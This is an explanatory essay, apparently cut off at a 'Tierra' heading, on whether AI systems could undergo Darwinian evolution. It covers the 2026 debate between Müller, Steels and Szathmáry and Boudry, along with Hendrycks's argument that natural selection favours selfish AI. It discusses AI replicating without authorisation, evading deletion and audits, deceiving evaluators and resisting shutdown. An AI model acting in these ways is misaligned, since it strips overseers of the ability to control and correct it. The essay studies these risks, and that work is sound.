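# Could generative, agentic and embodied AI soon lead to AI systems that evolve?

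## What evolvable AI is and what its proponents claim

Evolvable AI (eAI) means AI systems that can evolve in Darwin's sense. Such systems leave copies, the copies differ a little, and some of the differences affect how many copies each one leaves in turn. Three researchers set out the idea in April 2026: Viktor Müller, a biologist in Budapest who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, a Belgian AI and robotics researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, a Hungarian theoretical biologist. Their article, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), from KVAB, Steels's academy in Brussels, describes the article as an opinion piece. The article's argument rests on other people's experiments and on analogies with biology.

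The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". Components are the parts of a system, such as its code or instructions. Learning rules are the procedures by which it improves during training. Deployment conditions cover where it runs and what it is allowed to do. According to the abstract, such systems "may soon emerge from current trends in generative, agentic, and embodied AI".

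The abstract attaches no year to "soon" and no probability to "may". Steels sounds surer in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. He calls it "inevitable" that AI development will tap the power of evolution, "eventually, and probably soon". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) were more cautious in July, when they asked for "restrained confidence" in any talk of timescales in *Reply to Boudry*. There they base their call for regulation on the precautionary principle, arguing that if the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of human society, policy should address the worst outcome in that range. That argument would hold even if "soon" meant several decades, so their urgent tone is weak evidence about the timetable.

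### What each trend is supposed to add

Generative AI produces text, images or computer code after training on many examples. *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering* gives ChatGPT and Gemini as familiar cases. Generative AI gives evolution a good source of variation. Random changes to a computer program nearly always break it, but a language model can rewrite the program and often produce a version that runs. *When Large Language Models Meet Evolutionary Algorithms* lists many search programs that already use language models to mutate and recombine prompts, functions and code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the process could go further. According to a press summary of their article, The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they suggest that a model could reason about which new function would help it survive or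 replicate, and then adapt public code to supply it.

Agentic AI can take actions as well as answer questions. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* describes the usual design as a large language model joined to a persistent memory, a set of tools, and a control loop that determines when and in what order the agent acts. An agent with a command line can move files and start programs, so in principle it could install another instance of itself and pass on what its memory holds. The institute's release names agentic AI as the development most likely to produce systems that meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution.

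Embodied AI controls a machine in the physical world. *From Artificial to Embodied and Physical Intelligence in Smart Manufacturing* describes factory systems that change their control strategies and interactions in response to real-time feedback. The abstract's own example of progress here is AI that writes code for robots, which speeds up variation in how robots behave. A body also exposes a system to wear, energy shortage and damage, which could eventually act as selection pressures. Embodied AI contributes the least of the three, because a robot that writes better code for itself still has no offspring. *Self-Concern Across Scales* points out that embodied agents typically have neither heritable mutation nor fitness, and that when a simulation gives them both, a designer has chosen how to score them.

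### The conditions for Darwinian evolution

Evolution by natural selection doesn't require DNA. *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem* restates the biologist John Maynard Smith's general test for what can evolve this way: units must multiply, vary and inherit traits, and those inherited traits must affect their fitness. Fitness means how many surviving copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with its rivals.

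Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of a coding agent. It starts new copies from existing ones, which is multiplication. Each new copy begins with its parent's instructions and notes, which is heredity. The instructions vary from copy to copy, and the company makes more copies of the agents that finish more jobs. All the conditions hold, so the successful instructions become the most common over time. If two variants start in equal numbers and one leaves 10 percent more copies in each generation, it will outnumber the other about 117 to 1 after fifty generations.

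Evolution stops if any one of these conditions is missing. If every new agent starts from the original instructions, improvements are lost with the agents that made them. If copying is perfect, there are soon no differences left for selection to act on. This second case occurred in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), an experiment in which language models wrote the blueprints of their successors. Some populations set their mutation rate to zero, which no biological organism can do, and they stopped evolving although they continued to copy themselves.

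Sources differ on whether AI already meets the conditions for evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that it does, because people can copy models, the models vary, and some variants perform in ways that make their reuse more likely. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, a textbook page, likewise finds that AI development will probably satisfy a similar list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The institute's release, by contrast, places the fulfilment of all criteria in the near future. Much of the difference arises because the list does not specify who does the copying or the choosing. When engineers keep last year's best model and build on it, the conditions hold loosely, with people carrying out every step. Which steps still need people therefore matters more than whether AI can be said to evolve at all.

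### What could evolve

An AI system has several parts that people copy separately. The model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which produces a modified descendant. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour and is shared as a separate file. The scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that turn it into an agent.

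In a letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) proposed five checks for any deployed agent: whether it can start new instances; whether its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist in a heritable form; what makes those parts vary; what selects among them; and what access the agent has to resources such as browsers, cloud computers and robots. The table applies most of these checks to each candidate unit.

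| Unit | Who copies it | What a copy inherits | What varies | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developers; anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Nearly all of the model's learned behaviour | Weights, through fine-tuning or merging with another model | Test scores, running cost, the choices of developers and users |
| Adapter | People who share and download it | One added skill or style, usable only with a matching model | The added weights, through more training or mixing | Performance on a narrow task; popularity |
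| Prompt | Developers, users, automated search programs | The wording | Wording, as people or language models rewrite it | Scores on sample tasks; reuse |
| Memory file | The agent's operator; an agent with file access | Notes on past tasks, facts, preferences | The agent's own entries and deletions | Whether the operator keeps or clones the agent |
| Agent code | Programmers; the agent itself in some experiments | Tools, control loop, working habits | Edits by programmers or by agents | Tests of performance; adoption by users |
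| Robot | Engineers and factories | The design and control program | Body plan and control code | A designer's score, sales, physical failure |

The variation column is the most automated, with language models now doing much of the rewriting. People, or programs they wrote for the purpose, still do most of the copying and selecting. The robot row is the least automated. Even in evolutionary robotics, which evolves robot designs, researchers "hand-design the replicator" (*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*).

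These units also inherit traits differently from animals. A cloned agent inherits its parent's notes, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles their parent built through work. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The Hungarian institute's release lists it among the reasons AI could evolve faster than living things, along with the ability to improve by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Merging is another shortcut, which the authors compare to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, according to The Brighter Side of News.

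The units are also nested, which makes a lineage (a line of descent with inherited properties) harder to trace than a family tree. An operator can replace the model an agent runs on but keep the agent's memory and code. The memory's lineage then continues, but the old weights are no longer part of it. Anyone who claims to have seen an AI system evolve therefore needs to specify which part evolved.

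### Learning, self-modification and evolution

News about AI that "improves itself" can refer to different processes. A system learns when experience changes its behaviour. For example, a neural network in training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors, but it remains a single network throughout. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* treats neural learning as adaptation in an individual, and evolution as adaptation in a population whose members reproduce.

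A system modifies itself when it changes its own prompts, code, memory or weights. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a 2026 project in which an agent refined its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during a single continuous run. The agent changed without needing to produce offspring. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* makes the same distinction about recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that gets better at making itself better. The essay accepts that this might cause problems but argues that "it is not replication", and that without replication there is no Darwinian process.

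A population evolves when some of its members leave more descendants than others because of traits they pass on. In practice, a small change in how many versions of itself a program keeps can turn self-modification into evolution. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep the changes that perform better. If such an agent overwrites itself at each step, only one version exists at a time. If the program stores many versions and draws the next generation from the best of them, those versions form a population that meets all of Maynard Smith's conditions, with selection based on a test that the researchers wrote.

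### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry sort AI evolution by who controls it. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. Automated prompt search works this way today. In an ecosystem scenario, success depends on an open environment and human control erodes. Variants spread because they persist, obtain computing time or avoid deletion, whether or not anybody wanted them. The three researchers expect selfish replication in such settings to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation "even in very simple systems". They draw on decades of work with self-copying programs such as Tierra and Avida.

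In the breeder scenario, people control both the selection criteria and reproduction, but they can have one kind of control without the other. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies, yet people still choose which models to run. Their choices do not follow a shared plan, as a breeder's would. In the press summary, the authors observe that current language models can exploit the human desire for affection and attention. If users keep returning to the models that do this best, the trait can spread without anyone intending it. The Brighter Side of News reports that the authors see decentralised open-weight development as one reason to take the ecosystem scenario seriously.

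Müller and colleagues offer several reasons why AI breeding might turn into evolution that humans don't control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape human control, whereas cattle breeders selected for traits like milk yield, which don't help a cow escape the farm. Breeders will also have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare but catastrophic failures. They also think that deception gives a system leverage over people, and that this leverage could widen its abilities until they include replication with heritable variation. None of this requires superhuman intelligence. Even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the mammals it infects.

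Their broadest argument is that any attempt to control AI reproduction will, unless it is perfect, select most strongly for traits that defeat the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete". However, bacteria multiply without anyone's help, so those that survive a drug can replace those it kills. An AI variant that evades its controls gains no evolutionary advantage unless it can also reproduce, or get people to reproduce it. The argument explains why lost control would be hard to regain better than it explains how control would be lost. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who with Simon Friederich had earlier likened AI development to domestication, agrees that the danger deserves attention but places it further off.

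### Why the authors speak of a major transition

The article's subtitle refers to major transitions in evolution, an idea that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry published in 1995. A major transition is a change in how living things store and transmit information. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* adds a second feature from their work, which is that units that could replicate independently before the transition can replicate only as parts of a larger whole after it. The complex cell is the standard example. It most likely arose when a bacterium began living inside another microbe, and the descendants of both now reproduce together.

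Such changes matter because they alter what can evolve next. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* uses the example of chromosomes, which bundle genes so that they replicate at the same time. Selection could have favoured chromosomes simply for their stability or efficiency, but organisms that had them could then evolve gene networks that were not possible with separately replicating genes.

The press summary lists three signs that, in the authors' view, AI is on a similar path: systems are growing more complex, heredity is taking new forms in adapters and recipes for merging models, and teams of agents are starting to work as higher-level units. They call the possible outcome "Life 2.0". Open Forum's essay objects that the same things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they should not yet count as evidence of a major transition. The objection seems right, and the 1995 criterion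 about lost independence strengthens it. An operator can usually run or copy one agent without the rest of its team, which nobody can do with half of a complex cell.

The criterion is contested, though. Human language was on the original list of eight transitions, but critics pointed out that it does not merge free-living individuals into a new one. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers a rival possibility, that humans and AI together might become the new individual. AI would then evolve as part of a partnership instead of as a separate form of life.

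### The limits the authors concede

The authors do not claim that a new form of life has arrived. The Brighter Side of News reports three main reservations from their article: humans still maintain AI systems, deployment policy still limits open-ended evolution (evolution that keeps producing new adaptations instead of levelling off), and known agents could not fully replicate themselves. The authors also note that AI falls outside NASA's working definition of life, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". This point carries little weight, because the word "chemical" excludes all software.

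AI systems depend on people to power, cool, repair and pay for the computers they run on, but this dependence may offer less protection than it appears to. Viruses do not maintain themselves either, and they evolve very fast. *Self-Replicating Language Models* compares its own replicators to viruses because their surroundings ran, trained and sampled each model, as a host cell supplies its machinery to a virus. A dependent replicator can evolve for as long as its host keeps working. Its dependence lets people switch it off, provided that they know where it is running and want it to stop.

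Deployment policy is a different kind of barrier because it depends on people's decisions. A company can keep an agent in a sandbox (a closed test environment), but one manager, or one user with a downloaded model, can let it out. Evidence about capability does not indicate when someone might do so.

The concession about self-replication is going out of date fastest. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing two studies as proof that AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit prompting and had copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They added that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution" and that evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps". *Self-Replicating Language Models* has since reported heredity as well, with offspring models reproducing the blueprint that had built them, including its mutations, over multiple generations.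 None of these results directly contradicts the April wording, because it was qualified by the word "full". A system that copies its files and starts the copies running has done part of what a bacterium does, but it has not yet found, paid for and kept the computing resources it needs to continue running.

### The questions that evidence can address

The thesis breaks into four questions that researchers can study separately through experiments and observation. The first is whether AI systems can vary in ways that their descendants inherit. A convincing demonstration would follow a change through many generations and show that it still affected how the descendants fared. The second is whether AI systems can copy themselves. A single successful copy shows that they can, but spread depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of working copies that one copy makes before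 it is shut down. A hundred copies would shrink to about 35 after ten generations if R were 0.9, and grow to about 260 if it were 1.1.

Can AI systems sustain themselves, either by obtaining computing power and surviving updates, unpaid bills and deliberate removal, or by finding hosts that will do this for them? Does selection act on them outside human control? Good evidence of such selection would be a variant that spreads among systems in use because of a trait that no developer or user was selecting for.

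The breeder scenario needs only heritable variation, since people can do the copying, upkeep and selection. The ecosystem scenario requires the answer to all four questions to be "yes" for the same lineage at the same time. If one laboratory achieved heredity and another achieved self-copying, the ecosystem scenario would still not come about until a person or system combined the two.

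## Theory: what selection would do to AI systems

If a lineage of AI systems met every condition for evolution, which traits would spread in it? Theorists began to argue about this well before anyone could observe such a lineage. They mostly agree about how selection works, but disagree about who or what would do the selecting and how much that matters.

### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

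Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, set out the argument that most later writers either build on or attack. Dan Hendrycks is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, and he wrote the paper for a wide audience. It has four premises:

- AI development meets the conditions for natural selection.
- Competition between companies and between states weakens human control, so natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development.
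- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
- Selfish agents that are more intelligent than people could take control of the future away from them.

The premise that AI meets the conditions for natural selection is the easiest to accept. Hendrycks uses Richard Lewontin's three conditions, which are variation, heredity (Hendrycks calls it retention) and differences in fitness. He expects variation because individuals, companies and armies want different things from AI, which favours many specialised agents over a single all-powerful one. Heredity, in his account, needs only some resemblance between one generation and the next. Engineers create that resemblance when they copy a model, and also when they train a new one from scratch, because they reuse architectures and datasets that worked before. Fitness differs because people adopt and copy some systems more than others.

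Biologists usually hold that natural selection requires parents that produce offspring, not just resemblance between generations. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the environment produces two types of unit and an extinction destroys every unit at regular intervals. While a unit exists, it changes the environment in a way that makes more units of its own type likely later. Selection favoured the type that did this better, although no unit ever had offspring. This supports Hendrycks's view of heredity, since an AI model that nobody copies could still shape its successors through the text and user habits it leaves behind. But the simulation had two fixed types and no mutation, so it shows a change in the proportions of the two types, not the build-up of new adaptations.

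Hendrycks supports the premise about competition with examples from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models then developed abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each step developers gave up transparency for performance, and Hendrycks expects this to continue as they give agents vaguer goals and less oversight. This history shows that developers will accept opaque systems, but it is weaker evidence that they no longer do the selecting, because engineers adopted deep learning deliberately, for its results. Hendrycks also acknowledges that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition and so thwart natural selection.

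The paper uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, because the mother then mates with him sooner. Hendrycks suggests several ways AI could also become selfish. A company that tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law" gives it more options than one that says "don't break the law", so the less scrupulous agent will generally do better. Operators will also more often remove a system that is easy to switch off than one that has become entangled in daily operations. Animals do evolve altruism towards kin and towards partners who return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that either route would protect humans from AI that surpasses them. He points out that tigers and gorillas survive only at human discretion, though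 they are stronger than people.

The definition of "selfish" is too broad. It often covers an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. By the same standard, a combine harvester would be selfish because it replaces farm workers. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that selfish systems will spread, but much harder to conclude that the ones that spread will lie or resist being switched off.

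Hendrycks's longest example of evolution in technology even counts against the idea that selection will make AI selfish in the alarming sense, because selection favoured what users responded to. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, despite Microsoft's monopoly, because it was slow, unstable and open to attack, and Chrome spread because it suited them better. Whether AI becomes selfish in that sense therefore depends on whether it still has selectors and what they respond to.

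### Evolution without a breeder

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's argument concerns the case where nobody chooses which variants get copied. A variant's success then depends only on how many copies it leaves, so variants that spend effort on anything else become less common. They regard selfish behaviour as the default in an ecosystem, The Brighter Side of News reports. Their argument doesn't require AI to be hostile. According to the release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI and people draw on the same resources, so an efficient replicator would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive.

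Like rabies, a liver fluke that Hendrycks describes manipulates its host without intelligence. It makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow it. The fluke doesn't understand ants or cattle. Its ancestors happened to vary in ways that affected ants, and the successful variants left more descendants. For the same reason, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that human-level AI is the wrong milestone to watch, and that the more critical one may be the level of complexity at which AI can evolve towards further complexity.

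The rabies virus took a long time to evolve, though. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes the same point about the coronavirus behind COVID-19, whose lineage had gone through a vast number of generations of selection in wild animals before it reached people. The first AI replicators would have no such history, but they might not need one as long, since language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about persuasion and fraud. The biological cases therefore show that simple things can be dangerous manipulators, but they are a poor guide to how many generations AI would need to become one.

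Replicators could become resistant to control, as bacteria do to antibiotics, and would do so fastest when the control deletes most ordinary copies but misses many evasive ones. In a hypothetical example, a clean-up program deletes 99 percent of ordinary copies in each sweep but only half the copies of an evasive variant, and one copy in a thousand is evasive at the start. If both kinds multiply equally fast between sweeps, the evasive variant makes up about 5 percent of the survivors after one sweep, 71 percent after two and 99 percent after three. If the program instead deleted 20 percent of ordinary copies and 10 percent of evasive ones, the variant would take about 59 sweeps to make up half of the survivors.

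Sweeps that select for evasive variants can still wipe them out, however. In the example, the evasive variant loses half its copies in every sweep, so it dies out unless it more than doubles between sweeps, even if it has replaced all its rivals. Bacteria can double within hours, and a patient may carry billions of them, so a resistant mutant has many chances to arise and recover. An AI agent that needs costly hardware for each copy would have far fewer chances.

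Boudry accepts the resistance argument for AI that already reproduces in the wild, and agrees that it would be very hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe, because virus writers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites supports him only if the AI depends on people as a parasite depends on its host. An AI that merely competed with people for electricity and computing power would not depend on their survival. Boudry concedes in a footnote that human hunters exterminated several species of large animals, but adds that wild AI would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people.

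### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI development could satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". In their view, he shows that AI undergoes it in the minimal sense, which also covers dog breeding, and then predicts outcomes typical of blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology. He is right if the question is whether evolution happens at all, but the distinction matters for predicting behaviour, since wolves and spaniels both meet Lewontin's conditions and behave differently.

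The two philosophers borrow the idea of Darwinian spaces from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each population along several dimensions, such as how faithfully its members copy their traits, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on a member's own features rather than luck. Textbook cases score high on all of these. Slime moulds, human empires and most computer viruses are marginal cases. The viruses copy themselves well enough but have no source of mutation.

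Boudry and Friederich find that AI differs greatly from the textbook cases of evolution in several ways. Engineers redesign systems in large jumps, while organisms mostly change in small steps. (Cells with a nucleus make at most about one copying error per ten billion DNA letters in each generation.) Developers also borrow from one another, so lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people with some understanding of the systems direct both the variation, by designing changes, and the selection, by deciding what to keep.

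Some of these differences support the conclusion better than others. Borrowing is a weak reason for comfort, because bacteria also borrow genes, which, as Open Forum notes, saves them from waiting for the right mutation. Deliberate design is also a weak reason, since a designed trait can spread for reasons its designer never considered. The conclusion depends almost entirely on who does the selecting, which Boudry and Friederich themselves say is the more consequential part.

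Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs fully qualify, but house cats only partly do, since most of them choose their own mates. Breeders have kept many dog breeds meek by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding, which selects strongly against the traits that Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to do the same with systems that show signs of deceit or seeking power. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People also bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

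Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not undo all this. They point to aviation, where safety kept improving under fierce competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines that had accidents. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and nobody fully understands its inner workings, but they see no reason why either problem should favour selfishness in particular. The aviation example also seems to depend on crashes being obvious to everyone and harming the airline's own customers. If an AI system's faults are hard to see, or harm people who never bought it, market selection against those faults would be much weaker.

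They agree with Hendrycks only about AI systems that "go feral", meaning systems that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. Many generations of selection would probably make such systems strive to survive and resist being switched off. They can't rule out that someone will start such a competition, deliberately or by accident. They suggest that very intelligent AI that had escaped human control would plan its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That may be so, but it wouldn't reassure anyone worried about losing control of AI.

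Biology offers a precedent for escape from tight control. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that pass from one animal to another. Each began as an ordinary body cell, whose reproduction the body regulates closely, and became a lineage that has evolved independently for many generations. Such cancers are rare, given how many animals get cancer, but they show that past control over reproduction does not guarantee future control.

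### The Price equation

An equation that the American researcher George Price published in 1970 helps to locate the disagreement. It splits the change in any trait, from one generation to the next, into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in each member of the population, w is the number of descendants that member leaves, and Δz is the average value among its descendants minus its own value. A bar marks an average, Cov is a covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) and E is an average over all the parents. The covariance term is selection, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other term is change in transmission, which covers everything that makes descendants differ from their parents.

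In a hypothetical population of two coding agents, one ignores 10 percent of instructions to stop and leaves three copies, and the other ignores 2 percent and leaves one copy. The average rate starts at 6 percent. With perfect copying, it would rise to 8 percent, because three of the four copies would have the higher rate. Selection accounts for that rise of 2 points. But if engineers retrain all four copies and halve the rate in each, the average falls to 4 percent. Transmission then contributes minus 4 points, and the total change is minus 2.

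Deliberate redesign and the retraining of a model between versions both belong in the transmission part. Rainey compares this retraining to Lamarckian inheritance and calls it non-Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich can take this as support. If most of the change in AI comes from engineers who alter systems on purpose, selection accounts for the smaller share, and predictions based on selection alone will be poor.

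Hendrycks has three answers, though. The retraining in the example lowered the average only because the engineers knew about the fault and wanted to fix it. If they hadn't noticed it, selection would have kept raising the average. Redesign can also make things worse, for instance when a company removes checks to keep up with a rival. And much of what engineers call design is trying many versions and keeping the best, which is selection on a smaller scale, even though it falls under transmission in the equation.

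Hendrycks also overstates what the equation shows when he says that it formally justifies the conditions for evolution. The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population whose members have identifiable descendants, including dogs whose breeding people control, so it can't show that selfishness will win.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes a laboratory experiment with 60 small communities of bacteria, each a mixture of red and green cells. Green cells grow slightly faster, so their share tends to rise within every community. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half the communities and restarted from the rest. When they chose the survivors at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, the mixture lasted. Consistent selection between communities can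 therefore counteract a steady pressure within them, though in this experiment the researchers could easily see the trait and selected for it in every round.

### What breeding for intelligence does to control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claim that breeding AI for intelligence erodes control, as breeding cows for milk does not. This is a claim about two traits at once, and geneticists have an equation for that as well, an extension of the breeder's equation:

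Δz̄ = Gβ

β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly. G is a grid with the heritable variance of each trait and the covariance between them, which measures how far descendants inherit the two together. A breeder who selects on one trait drags the other along in proportion to the covariance.

Suppose the traits are capability and evasiveness, meaning a tendency to get around human control, and each has a heritable variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5. If developers select on capability alone with a strength of 0.8, capability rises by 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 per generation. Evasiveness also rises, by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, even though developers did not select for it. If they also select against evasiveness with a strength of −0.4, evasiveness stays constant (0.4 − 0.4 = 0), but the capability gain drops to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The table also shows results for other values of the covariance.

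| Covariance | Selection on capability | Selection on evasiveness | Capability gain | Change in evasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.72 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

All these numbers are invented, and the equation assumes that the variances and the covariance stay roughly constant, although engineers could change them at any time. It does show that the claim depends on the covariance. If the covariance is positive, a developer who keeps AI controllable gives up part of the capability gain in each generation, a quarter at 0.5 and about four fifths at 0.9. Hendrycks's worry about competition applies in this case, because a rival who skips the safety selection improves faster. If the covariance is zero, the problem disappears, and if it is negative, selecting for capability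 makes AI easier to control.

So the covariance is the disputed quantity, and both sides argue about it mainly by analogy. Boudry's example is chess programs. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now play far better than any human, but nobody has found them harder to control. That is a covariance of about zero, but chess strength gives a program no way to influence anything outside the game. By contrast, the skills that make an agent useful for writing software and dealing with people would also help it evade control if it were inclined to. Boudry's better point is that ability and inclination are separate traits. Greater intelligence almost certainly makes a system more able to evade control, but it is much less clear whether it makes the system more inclined to do so.

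Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's argument that successive models have scored better on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. This doesn't settle the covariance either, because developers constantly train and select against bad behaviour. The trend shows the net result of their efforts, as in the second row of the table, rather than the effect of selection for capability alone.

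Another assumption in the example was that developers can see all of the evasiveness. If audits catch only half of it, the trait can be split into a visible and a hidden part. We assume that the two parts vary independently and that each has a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.25 with capability. Selection of −0.4 against the visible part now holds that part at zero, while capability rises by 0.7 per generation and the hidden part by 0.2. Auditors would therefore record no change in evasiveness over ten generations, although the hidden part would have risen by 2.

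The result depends on how visible and hidden evasiveness are correlated. If one underlying disposition produces both, selecting against visible evasiveness also reduces the hidden kind, and incomplete audits still help. If some models look well behaved because they are good at hiding, the correlation is negative, and audits make hidden evasiveness grow faster. In that case, the resistance argument also applies inside the laboratory.

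### Can careful breeding fail?

An exchange in 2026 came to centre on what audits miss. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had objected in their April article that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Once a system's weights are public, other people may select it for virality or for getting past filters, even if its developer bred it to be docile.

Boudry replied that this still isn't blind selection. Old crop varieties and dog breeds diverged because the countless farmers who bred them wanted different things. Having many selectors should likewise make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type, as long as they want different things. If most users respond to flattery, their choices will push AI in one direction. Boudry would still call the result a human failing, like the addictive cigarettes that tobacco companies designed. Calling it that directs attention to the companies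 when people look for a remedy, but the product is just as harmful.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues pointed to the rare failures that breeders can miss because they see only outward behaviour. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that all breeders worked this way until recently, and that people selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already granted that opaque methods carry risks, citing potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

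Boudry is right about the history, but the comparison leaves out scale. If testers run 10,000 trials of a model and see no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the upper 95 percent confidence limit). At that rate, a model that handles 100 million tasks a day would fail 30,000 times a day. Unlike a breeder's mistake with a single dog, a fault in a model is shared by every copy. Müller and colleagues have the stronger case on this point, but it concerns the safety of breeding. A rare failure would matter for evolution only if it helped the system leave more copies.

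The two could meet on the question of deception. Boudry and Friederich argued that the fear of AI faking obedience to pass selection is close to circular, because a system must already be selfish before it has anything to hide. Müller and colleagues hold that it makes no difference whether deception evolves or emerges from training, since it gives AI the same leverage over people. Boudry answers that what looks like deception in a language model is imitation of human text. A moth with false eyespots spreads its genes if the trick works, whereas a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whom it fools.

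That last claim seems too strong. Hendrycks points out that people reward a model for answers they believe to be true, so it can gain by telling them what they expect to hear. If developers then release the models that people rate highly and build the next ones from them, misleading answers do affect which models are built upon. Selection can act on this habit whatever its origin, which also weakens the charge of circularity. The feedback is weak, though, and developers can break it if they detect the habit and train it away. As Boudry says, the process would be properly Darwinian only if deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations.

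### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, two evolutionary biologists, question whether humans and AI must evolve as rivals. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they propose that the two could become a single evolutionary individual, with people providing energy and reproduction and AI handling information. They see early signs in people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on which partners and jobs people find. The combined unit would also need heredity. Rainey's earlier article suggests this could arise if parents' AI devices passed their algorithms to their children's devices. Families would then inherit a working partnership along with their genes, and the partnerships that served families best would leave the most descendants. According to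 his 2026 article, present-day language models fall short of this because they persist and influence human evolution but don't reproduce. Rainey thinks such a transition could begin soon, but selection on families would still work at the pace of human generations, far more slowly than the selection Hendrycks or Müller and colleagues describe. The proposal doesn't exclude their scenario, since Rainey and Hochberg also warn that AI that evolved by itself in a Darwinian way could become uncontrollable.

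## Experiments with self-copying computer programs

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry predict parasitism and cheating among AI systems, relying on experiments in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. These programs are far simpler than any AI system, but a researcher can follow them for thousands of generations and trace the ancestry of each one.

### Tierra

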